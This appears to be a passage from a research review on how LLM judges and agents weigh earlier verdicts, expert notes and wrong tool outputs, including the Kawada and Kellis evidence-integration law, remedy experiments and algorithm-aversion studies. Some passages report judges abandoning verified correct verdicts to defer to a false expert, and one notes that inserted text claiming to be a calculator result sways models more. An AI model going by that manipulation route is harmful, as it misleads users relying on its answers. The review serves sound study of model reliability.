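Longer investigations, measured in turns (steps in which the judge reasons or uses its tools), had fewer harmful flips among the open-weight judges but more among the Claude judges. The correlation between the number of turns a judge took and whether its verdict flipped was −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen, compared with +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet. If judges went wrong because they investigated too little, the correlation should have been negative for all four.

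Brown and colleagues write that the cue most affects the judges that investigate hardest. But they did not control how long a judge worked, so the correlation does not show that investigating makes a judge more likely to defer. Difficult items could cause both longer investigations and more deference. Suppose judges take 5 turns on clear items and flip 10% of their verdicts, but take 20 turns on ambiguous items and flip 40%. Longer runs would then have more flips even if an extra turn never changed a verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to expect more flips on ambiguous items, as it cites a test of 12 models in which earlier judgements had the most influence on items the model was unsure about.

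The conflict itself may also lengthen a run. In the database example, the judge had already confirmed that the records were there, and it then ran more checks to reconcile this with the expert's claim. Differences between datasets could also contribute, because judges had a soft limit of 40 tool calls on two of them and no limit on the other three. Correlations of this size account for only about 5% of the variation in the Claude judges' flips.

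A proper test would randomly assign different amounts of investigation to the same items. Two experiments come close by controlling how much a model reasons, but their results conflict. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models gave correct answers instead of deferring when they used maximum reasoning. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a low earlier score for a text it was grading. This lowered the model's score by 0.43 points out of 5, and by 0.63 points when it had to analyse the text step by step first. That result comes from a single text, and neither experiment let the models gather new evidence.

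### The cost of ignoring earlier verdicts

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. They also measured helpful flips, in which the note corrects a verdict that was originally wrong.

| Remedy | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 18%, 5% | 30%, 12% |
| Require evidence for every requirement | 18%, 16% | 30%, 19% |
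| Add advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 18%, 8% | 30%, 13% |
| Review each verdict of failure for missing evidence | 18%, 16% | 30%, 29% |

The simple instruction prevented the most harmful flips but also more than half of the helpful ones. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of false note it had to defend against.

Not every lost correction reflected good judgement. In 29% of the helpful flips across the four judges, the judge simply deferred to a note that happened to be right. In 38%, it reinterpreted the same evidence, and in the other 33%, the note led it to run a new check that settled the matter. In one such check, an agent had wrongly claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge's access. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but when given a note that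 the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, which did not include the film.

Whether the instruction improves Sonnet's accuracy depends on how often the notes are right. The following estimates use the rates in the table and assume that the notes' errors are unrelated to Sonnet's and that a note never changes a verdict it matches. The instruction would improve accuracy only if fewer than about two-thirds of the notes were right. If 90% were right, it would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

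Opus is the easiest judge to mislead, but by the same reasoning it would also gain the most from a reliable expert. With notes that were right 90% of the time, Opus's accuracy would rise from 76% to about 87% and Sonnet's from 75% to about 81%.

Training, like an instruction, can make a model distrust information indiscriminately. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training a model only to resist misleading information made it less accurate when the information was correct or absent. Its proposed training method gives equal weight to examples with misleading, correct, irrelevant and no added information. In Kapetanovic's experiments, a warning to disregard earlier judgements reduced the share of GPT-4.1's correct classifications that switched to a false earlier label from 10.2% to 4.3%, but it did not reduce the influence of a low earlier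 score.

### Automation bias, authority or confirmation bias

The note in the main experiment came from a human expert, so the result is not strictly automation bias. The automated checker's influence on Sonnet suggests that a machine's verdict would also overturn some correct judgements, but Brown and colleagues did not measure this directly.

Chaughule and colleagues tested a system in which a model judges possible money laundering after seeing an automated risk score. On cases where the written facts settled the answer but the score contradicted it, Llama 3.1 8B followed the score in 96% of judgements, Qwen2.5 14B in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%. The prompt told the models to match their verdict to the score, so these rates partly reflect instruction-following. When the evidence consisted of anonymous numbers that the models could not interpret, all four models tested followed the score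 every time under that prompt. Chaughule and colleagues point out that following the score in this situation is not irrational when the detector behind it is fairly good.

Brown and colleagues call their effect confirmation bias. *Justice at Risk?* defines this as the influence of existing beliefs and expectations on how a person seeks, selects and interprets information. The term fits the judges that stopped searching early or read a borderline fact more harshly. It fits less well when a judge accurately reports that all the evidence contradicts the expert but follows the expert anyway, which is better described as deference to authority.

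Deferring to the expert can be reasonable. If a judge is right 76% of the time, an expert 95%, and their errors are unrelated, the expert will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. The judges had no record of the expert's accuracy, but a confident expert sounds reliable. Deferring was an error in the database case because the judge had counted the records itself, so the expert was unlikely to be right.

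A judge that serves as an independent check has another reason not to defer to the expert. If its verdict includes the expert's, anyone who later combines the two will count the expert twice. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* distinguishes information that affects how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis from information that affects only the examiner's prior belief. The expert's bare verdict is the second kind, because it does not change how likely 200 correct records would be if the agent had failed.

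Forensic laboratories have this problem when a second examiner verifies the first one's work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. Knowledge of that conclusion had more influence when the first examiner had higher professional status.

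Hiding an earlier verdict from a model can take more than removing it from the prompt. Chaughule and colleagues removed the risk score from the judge's prompt, but the model that gathered the evidence had already seen it. The score affected what that model looked up, so the judge's evidence still partly revealed whether the score was high or low.

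## How a wrong tool answer enters a model's decision

The judges that confirmed the facts and then deferred to a false expert verdict show that a model can abandon a correct opinion. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studies how a tool's report affects an opinion the model has already formed. In its example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator reports 137 instead of 127. The mistake is hard to spot at a glance because 137 passes a quick check of the last digit, which 138 would fail. Kawada and Kellis measured the model's opinion before showing it the tool's answer, so they could calculate how far the answer moved that opinion.

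### The evidence-integration law

Before a model sees the calculator's report, it already gives each possible answer some probability. Kawada and Kellis propose that the report changes the odds between two answers as follows:

final log-odds = weight × prior log-odds + push

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The prior log-odds compare 137 with 127 before the report arrives, and the push is what the report adds in favour of 137. In symbols, for a proposed answer v and any other answer y:

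log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

Here q is the model's probability without the report, p is its probability with the report, w is the weight and φ is the push.

Bayes' rule, the standard this report uses to judge over-trust, has the same form with a weight of one. A weight below one means the model discounts its own opinion when evidence arrives.

The weight on the model's own odds can change which answer it favours. In an invented example, the model initially favours 127 over 137 by 50 to 1 and considers no other answers. A push of 3 multiplies the odds on 137 by e³, or about 20. With a weight of one, the odds become 50 to 20 in favour of 127, so 137 has a probability of about 29%. With a weight of 0.4, the model's own odds shrink to about 4.8 to 1, and the same push makes 137 the favourite, with a probability of about 81%.

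On arithmetic, the nine models that Kawada and Kellis measured had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight below one can be appropriate because it corrects for overconfidence. For example, a model that gives odds of 50 to 1 but is right only five times in six should treat those odds as 5 to 1. The models' initial opinions were often poor. In one analysis, a model gave its most common wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on 77% to 96% of the problems.

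The model's overconfidence cannot explain everything, though, because a correction for it should be the same size wherever the number came from. The weight was between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user mentioned the number and between 0.00 and 0.44 when the same number came from a tool.

The measured pushes were also much larger than in the example, between 7 and 36. A push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, enough to overcome prior odds of 50 to 1 against the tool's answer even with a weight of one. With pushes this large, the weight matters mainly when the tool's answer starts with very low odds. If the initial odds against 137 were 22,000 to 1 (log-odds of −10), a push of 7 would raise its probability to about 5% with a weight of one and 95% with a weight of 0.4.

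A large push can be reasonable for a calculator. Under Bayes' rule, the correct push depends on how often the tool is right and how unlikely it is to give this particular answer by mistake. If a calculator is right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on 1,000 values, the correct push is about 13.8. The average pushes for tool results ranged from about 16 to 36, depending on the model. With mistakes spread the same way, a push of 16 would be right for a calculator that fails about once in 9,000 uses, which a calculator could easily achieve, but a push of 36 would require one that fails about once in four trillion.

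### Measuring the opinion first

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They ran over ten million trials across eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, systems of linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics. In millions of these trials, the models answered without any suggestion.

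The researchers first had a model answer each arithmetic problem 48 times on its own to measure how often it was right and which mistake it made most often. They also calculated the exact probability the model gave to each number they planned to show it. They then presented the number either in a user's sentence, such as "For reference, my calculator showed 137", or as the result of a tool call the model appeared to have made.

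Some of the wrong numbers were 10, 30 or 90 too high, which kept the last digit correct. Others were 11, 29 or 89 too high, which changed it, and a "near miss" was only 1 too high. Most of the analysis used problems that a model got right between 10% and 90% of the time on its own.

The models ran with their reasoning stage switched off, and the main prompts allowed only the answer, with no explanation or working. A person under the same rule could not do the sum on paper before deciding whether to believe the calculator. The arithmetic results therefore show a model's immediate response to a tool, and a model that could work through the problem first might behave differently.

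### The mistakes a model was already inclined to make

Models were most likely to adopt a wrong number when it was the mistake they usually made unaided. The table compares these mistakes with other wrong numbers that were about as far from the correct answer and had the same relation to its last digit, but that the model never gave in its 48 unaided answers.

| Model | Weight, user's sentence | Weight, tool result | Adopted another wrong number | Adopted its usual mistake |
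|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 46.7% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 62.6% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 55.5% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 6.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 66.3% | 97.1% |

These gaps overstate how much more persuasive the usual mistake is, because a model would sometimes have made that mistake without any suggestion. A rational model would also need less evidence for an answer that already seems likely. The weights on the models' prior leanings were below one, which is less than Bayes' rule would give them.

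The finding is more useful as a warning about which tools to combine with which models. If a tool is wrong on 10% of problems, the rates in the table imply that Gemma-4-31B would adopt the tool's wrong answer on about 0.7% of all problems if the tool's errors were arbitrary, but on 6.5% if they matched the model's own errors. Kawada and Kellis point out that AI agents built on the same family of models may share their mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

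All nine models adopted the wrong number less often when a user wrote "I believe the answer is" instead of "my calculator showed". The median drop was about 18 percentage points. The name of the tool made little difference. Anyone who can insert text into a prompt can therefore gain extra influence by claiming to report a calculation. Kawada and Kellis recommend verifying where a tool result came from by some means outside the text.

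Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, however, adopted wrong answers less often from a tool than from a user across word problems, linear equations and logic puzzles.

### Help on hard problems and harm on easy ones

A wrong answer can improve a model's accuracy on problems it almost never solves alone. On these problems, a near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. But near misses lowered that share from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems the models usually solved alone, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems they always solved alone.

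A wrong answer that is only 1 too high can help because it gives the model a rough idea of the correct one. A tool with larger errors would presumably help less. Kawada and Kellis summarise the result by saying that the wrong answer acts as evidence, which helps weaker models and harms stronger ones, but these figures compare the same models on problems of different difficulty. A stronger model would be harmed more often mainly because it finds more problems easy.

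They also derive how reliable a tool must be before it is worth consulting:

break-even reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong answer) / (accuracy with a correct answer − accuracy with a wrong answer)

For the problems with 76.3% accuracy alone and 22.4% after a near miss, the break-even reliability is 53.9 / 72.6, or about 74%, if we assume that a correct suggestion would raise accuracy to 95%. For the hardest problems the formula gives a negative number, so even a tool whose answer is always 1 too high would help. For problems that a model always solves alone, no tool can help, and any tool that is sometimes wrong will do harm.

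Eight of the nine models each had a single level of unaided accuracy above which near misses did harm, ranging from 16% for Qwen3-4B to 47% for the two largest Qwen models. Neither always using a tool nor never using it can therefore be best for all problems, but always using it was the better of the two. With a tool that was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave near misses, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only where it helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

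### Measuring checking and use separately

To separate checking an answer from using it, Kawada and Kellis gave each model three tasks on the same problem, each in a separate conversation. In the first, the model solved the problem alone. In the second, it judged whether a proposed answer was correct. In the third, the same proposed answer came from a user or a tool, and the model had to answer the original problem.

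The most extreme results came from logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x8 is true", and the model must choose true or false for every variable so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be difficult, but checking one only requires reading down the list.

When the twelve models could write out their working, eleven rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When the models later received the same solutions as suggestions, they adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. For example, Qwen3-32B rejected all the invalid solutions it judged, then adopted all of them when they were suggested.

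This is weaker evidence of a gap between checking and use than it appears. The checker received only invalid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. That is a serious possibility, because ten of the twelve models did no better than chance when giving one-word verdicts on a mixture of valid and invalid solutions. A separate test on individual conditions is better evidence of competence, since eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

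Besides their purpose, the two tasks differed in whether the models could write out their working. They could when judging a solution but not when solving the puzzle, so they may never have checked the suggestion while solving. The puzzle prompt also required a value for every variable. If a model detected that a suggestion was invalid but could not find a valid solution, repeating the suggestion was probably no worse than guessing. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles alone.

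The genetics problems make a fairer test, because the checker judged both valid and invalid answers. The model had to assign genes to family members consistently with their observed traits and the rules of inheritance. Gemma-4-31B checked these assignments perfectly and adopted only 17.7% of the invalid ones. In most cases where it had rejected the suggestion when checking, it gave its own valid solution. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 85% and adopted 19% of the suggestions it had rejected. Qwen3-4B had a balanced accuracy of 78% and adopted 89%. Even in this experiment, therefore, not all language models adopted nearly every suggestion they had rejected.

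Difficulty cannot fully explain why models adopted answers they had rejected. On a set of quantum mechanics problems, Qwen3-32B found the right answer 99.5% of the time when working alone, but it adopted 99.2% of the wrong answers it had rejected. However, its balanced accuracy as a checker was only 68% because it also rejected more than half of the correct answers.

Kawada and Kellis also report that rejecting an answer hardly changed how often a model adopted it. In 34 of 42 combinations of model and task in physics and biology, the adoption rate for rejected wrong answers was within one percentage point of the rate for all wrong answers. This does not by itself show that checks have no effect on use, because if a model rejects 99% of the wrong answers, the two groups are almost identical and their adoption rates have to be close. The comparison is more informative when a model can tell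 correct answers from wrong ones but does not reject all the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B met this condition on a task that required reversing a DNA sequence and swapping each base for its partner. It accepted 76% of the correct answers and rejected 63% of the wrong ones, and its adoption rate was somewhat lower for the answers it had rejected.

On problems about electrical circuits, Gemma-4-31B adopted 93% of wrong tool answers when it had to reply with the answer alone. When it could write out its working, adoption fell to 45% in the third of trials where it wrote the least and 21% in the third where it wrote the most. In 54 of the 196 cases where it still adopted the wrong answer, its working contained every correct value, so it had solved the problem and then given the tool's answer instead.

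Most of the other models hardly used the opportunity. Ten of the twelve typically wrote at most 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of working, out of an allowed 4,096. Permitting a model to check is therefore not enough. Liu and Gao also found this when they printed the relevant line of code beside each note.

### What happens inside the models

Kawada and Kellis also intervened in the internal calculations of several models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for every position in the text. Researchers can copy a state from one run into another and see whether the answer changes.

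Researchers compared runs that showed Llama-3.1-8B its usual mistake with runs that showed it a different wrong number. They then copied the model's internal state between runs, one position at a time. In the early layers, copying the state at the shown number had the larger effect on the model's preference, but in the later layers, copying it at the position where the model writes its answer had more effect. This change came about 79% of the way through the model, and about 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B. The suggested number therefore seems to enter the answer late. However, the researchers had chosen problems where the suggestion made a difference, and copying the state at the answer position reversed the model's preference on only 19% of them.

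Another intervention stopped later positions from attending to the shown number. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking this in layers 20 to 28 cut the probability of the suggested mistake to roughly a quarter of its previous value. This was close to the probability without any suggestion, which implies that the suggestion had not erased the model's original answer. Blocking unrelated words in the question had almost no effect.

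Llama also did more than copy whatever number appeared nearby. It gave the number as its answer 86% of the time when the prompt proposed it as the answer, but only 33% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an unrelated problem. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the model's internal preference rose more for the number from the unrelated problem than for the proposed answer.

To study checking, the researchers looked for an internal pattern that distinguished wrong numbers with the correct last digit from wrong numbers with an incorrect one. They could tell the two kinds apart from the model's internal state 84% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 75% in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 47% expected by chance. When they varied the strength of this pattern, Gemma's adoption of the suggested number rose from 37% to 53% across the range they tested, while Llama's hardly changed. Llama therefore represented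 the information at least as clearly as Gemma did, but the information had little effect on its answer.

The strong effect appeared in one of the six models, so it does not establish a difference between the two families. The same intervention did not change how often the larger Gemma-4-31B adopted suggestions, and it changed the rate by only one to three percentage points in three Qwen models.

The researchers then split the model's internal state into a part that corresponds closely to words the model might produce and a remainder. In runs where the model could adopt a suggestion, they replaced one part at a time with the same part from runs where it had not adopted one.

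| Part of the state replaced | Llama-3.1-8B adopted (of 60) | Qwen3-8B adopted (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 25 |
| All | 0 | 13 |
| Part related to words | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |

The part related to words had no effect on the decision, which suggests that a model's explanation may come from a different process than its answer. But this separation depends on the method. When Kawada and Kellis divided Llama's state with a sparse autoencoder instead, both parts affected the decision.

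The researchers also asked Llama to judge the suggested numbers. Before answering the problem, it called 58 of the 60 wrong numbers correct, so in this test it was already failing to check them before it decided whether to use them. After answering, it called only 29 of them correct, close to the 28 it had adopted. When the researchers altered its state so that it adopted none of them, it called all 60 incorrect. A verdict given after a decision is therefore poor evidence of what caused the decision.

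Such mechanisms may also be unstable, so one found in a set of arithmetic problems may not be the one that matters elsewhere. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads favour facts from the prompt and others favour facts the model learned in training, but they can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

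### Earlier tests of wrong documents and broken tools

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on questions accompanied by information that was sometimes wrong. When a model's own answer was right and the supplied one was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer 31% of the time and GPT-4o did so 61% of the time. When the model was wrong and the information was right, both followed the information about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better than GPT-4o at telling when to trust the information, rather than just less trusting of it.

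In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested models with a broken calculator. They generated 300 arithmetic problems and corrupted the results by replacing a digit, changing the magnitude or reversing the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models often accepted wrong results that came without an error message, and a short warning in the prompt helped them detect the errors.

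Kawada and Kellis object that tests with arbitrary errors can miss the most dangerous case, in which the tool returns a wrong answer the model already finds plausible. A model can easily notice a reversed sign, but not its own usual mistake. Their main advance on these studies was to measure how plausible each model found each wrong answer before showing it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* refines the measurement of how models respond to faults by separating noticing a fault from recovering from it, and by comparing each model with its own performance when the tools work. Faults without an error message are still the hardest to handle.

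*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile earlier results that seemed contradictory. In one study, models kept to what they had learned in training 47% of the time when a text disagreed. In another, they followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The first study only swapped names in existing texts, while the second used fluent passages that supported the false answer. In terms of Kawada and Kellis's law, the second kind of text would produce a larger push.

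### What the law leaves unexplained

The law describes how a model's odds change, but not why the weight and the push have the values they do. Llama-3.3-70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles. The particular combination of model and subject accounted for about half to four-fifths of the variation in the factors that affected adoption. So neither a model's size nor its results in one subject is enough to predict how it will treat a tool in another.

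Researchers also estimate the push from a model's behaviour, which makes it easy to fit the law to results they already have. For a stricter test, Kawada and Kellis estimated the law without the near misses and then predicted how often models would adopt them. The prediction was fairly close for Llama-3.3-70B (49% predicted, 42% actual) but poor for Qwen3-14B (69% predicted, 35% actual). It was too high for eight of the nine models.

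The simplest form of the law assumes that a report affects only the answer it proposes. But the proposed answer received only between 31% and 60% of the total push, and the rest went to other numbers. The correct answer often received some of the rest, which may be how a wrong but close report helps a model with problems it cannot solve alone.

The law predicts better when there are two different messages. Because the weight applies again each time a message arrives, a model that gives its original opinion a weight of 0.4 after one message would give it only 0.16 after two. The law therefore predicts that later messages count for more than earlier ones, and that a second message that agrees with the first adds less than the first did. Both predictions held, although the predicted sizes of the effects were often wrong.

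Repeating an identical tool result up to eight times had little further effect in most models, which the law does not predict. This result is reasonable, since repeating a calculation that has already gone wrong provides no new evidence.

### Whether stronger models do the same

Researchers can measure the weight only if they can see the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. For models without available probabilities, the law is still a prediction. Evidence about stronger models therefore comes from how often they adopt wrong answers.

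*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted corrupted search results about half the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but these four are well ahead of the open models that Kawada and Kellis tested. Strong models therefore still adopt false tool results, but the study does not show how much of this is over-trust. Its questions came from FreshQA, which includes many facts that change over time, so the models often had good reason to trust a search over their own memory.

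*Three Regimes* cites a clearer case, in which GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate on questions it could answer from its training, but only 33.7% accurate when the prompt contained plausible information that contradicted what it had learned.

Adoption rates also vary by type of tool. Across the main set of models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, they averaged 68% for search results, 40% for answers from another AI agent and 36% for program output. A model can often estimate what a program should return, but it may have no independent way to check a search result.

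Current models usually reason at length before they answer, but Kawada and Kellis prevented this in their main tests. When two Qwen models reasoned first, they adopted fewer corrupted results from all three kinds of tool, at least for one of the two kinds of corruption. But *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which tested Claude and Qwen models with reasoning on and off, found that even with reasoning on, sources with faulty numbers influenced the models about as much as sources with plausible numbers. Sources with obviously faulty methods had very little influence.

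Reasoning can also lead a model to trust a tool too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases in which models used tools to solve mathematical problems. When a model's own reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, the model kept to its reasoning more than half the time, including in cases where its final answer was wrong. The law may explain this, because a model that has already worked out an answer may be so sure of it that even a large push from the tool does not change it. Tests that demand an immediate answer may therefore exaggerate how far a model that reasons first would defer to a broken calculator, and they would not measure how often it ignores a working one.

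## Models that can see how often a source is wrong

In most experiments on models so far, the model had no record of how often its source was right, so following a false signal may have been a reasonable guess. That explanation no longer applies when the prompt shows the source's past mistakes or states its failure rate, because researchers can then calculate how much trust the source deserves.

### Ratings and bets

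*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared models' trust in human experts and in algorithms. The main tests, run in mid-2024, used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. Much better models have since replaced all eight, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

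Each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. The prompt gave no information about how well either performed. On average, every model trusted the experts more, by 5 to 31 points. The gap tended to be larger on tasks where people also prefer a human, which suggests that the models learned this preference from human writing. The comparison was slightly unfair, because the prompt named a relevant professional but only "an algorithm". The gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompt described an expert algorithm.

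For six of the tasks, the models also had to bet $100 on which of two sources would get the next case right. A prompt might show ten past predictions by a cardiologist and ten by an algorithm, along with what actually happened. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better source in half of the prompts, so a model that always backed the better source would have bet on the algorithm half the time. The models bet on it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict student performance or reoffending. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where they chose it in 53% of cases, chose the cardiologist in 35%, and made no choice in the rest.

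Ten predictions from each source are enough to decide which one to bet on. Suppose someone considers every level of accuracy equally likely at first, then sees the cardiologist get nine of the ten cases right and the algorithm five. They should be about 97% sure that the cardiologist is more accurate. Strong prior trust in algorithms could outweigh this evidence, but the models had rated the human experts as more trustworthy.

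The table shows the share of correct bets on a typical task, calculated from Bo and colleagues' regression estimates. It includes results from a January 2026 repetition with newer models.

| Models | Correct bets when the human was better | Correct bets when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
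| Larger, January 2026 | 97% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models chose a worse algorithm over a better human about two times in three. The larger ones usually chose the better human, but they still made this mistake far more often than they chose a worse human over a better algorithm. Bo and colleagues conclude that the 2024 models generally chose the worse algorithm, which is true only of the smaller ones.

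The models had to reply with only their choice, so some of the smaller ones may not have been able to count the correct predictions. But poor counting alone would cause errors in both directions. When Bo and colleagues called both sources algorithms, the models as a group had no consistent preference. The labels "human" and "algorithm" therefore seem to have swayed many of the bets that the models could not work out.

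Bo and colleagues interpret the reversal between ratings and bets as a conflict between what economists call stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. However, the models saw the sources' records only when they bet, so the two tests differed in information as well as format. Asking models to rate the sources after seeing the records, or to bet without seeing them, would separate the effect of the information from that of the format.

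### The 2026 repetition

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. These models nearly always bet on the better source. They still did so slightly more often when that source was the algorithm, but the difference was only a few percentage points and not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The average gap between the ratings for experts and algorithms was close to zero, and only GPT-5's was significant, in favour of algorithms. However, all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. In 2024, models said they trusted humans more but then bet on algorithms. The newer models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets.

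These results show little sign of over-trust in newer models when a source's whole record is in the prompt. But the test is easy, because one source is right nearly twice as often as the other. It would be harder if the accuracies were 70% and 60%, or if the model had to work out the record from a long conversation.

### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

Bo and colleagues adapted the bets from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of that paper's five studies, 361 people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus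 of up to $10.

Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in three of their four other studies, including two in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The remaining study had no comparison group. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its forecasts, although the difference was not significant in one study.

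In the first study, people who had seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who had not. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In a study where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. They still thought the model was more accurate, so their lower opinion of it does not explain why many of them bet against it.

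Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. On average, they moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88% of people chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% chose the algorithm's over their own.

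The results probably differ mainly because nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Before seeing any forecasts, Dietvorst's participants also preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of an algorithm and lower it too far after seeing errors.

Preferring an algorithm's advice is also different from over-trusting it. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave one other person's estimate a weight of 0.24, when averaging it with their own would have meant 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34, but would have done best to adopt it outright.

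A meta-analysis of 163 studies, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, found that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer humans. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people were more favourable to AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. The newer models were likewise more favourable to AI in their ratings than in their bets.

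Bo's bets are only loosely comparable to Dietvorst's experiment. Dietvorst's algorithm was always better than the human, so the experiment could detect only under-use of algorithms. Bo's models always saw both records before betting, so the bets can't show whether seeing an algorithm's mistakes lowered the models' trust in it. Also, most of Dietvorst's participants chose between the algorithm and themselves, while the models chose between two outside sources.

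### Calculating the right amount of trust

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, went further and gave models all the information they needed to calculate the best decision. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners. The prompt gives the partners' chance of success, how that chance may change, and the cost of each action. The model makes three decisions in sequence, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or help a partner improve. Chu and Huang worked through every possible sequence of events to find the choice with the lowest expected cost for each decision.

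In one scenario, a partner has three jobs to do. The first and last are of type X, and the second is of type Y. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good and succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate a job for free and find out whether the partner succeeded, or pay for a backup that guarantees success but learn nothing about the partner.

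| Job | Cost of a failure | Backup fee |
|---|---|---|
| First (X) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Second (Y) | 8 | 2.6 |
| Third (X) | 12 | 3.5 |

After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it good or weak with equal probability. The best decisions follow from Bayes' rule:

- **First job:** The partner succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Delegating therefore costs 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 on average, which is less than the backup fee.
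- **Third job, if the first succeeded:** Success raises the probability that the partner is good at X to 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875, and the possible reset lowers it to 0.725. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of succeeding. Delegating costs 0.265 × 12 = 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup.
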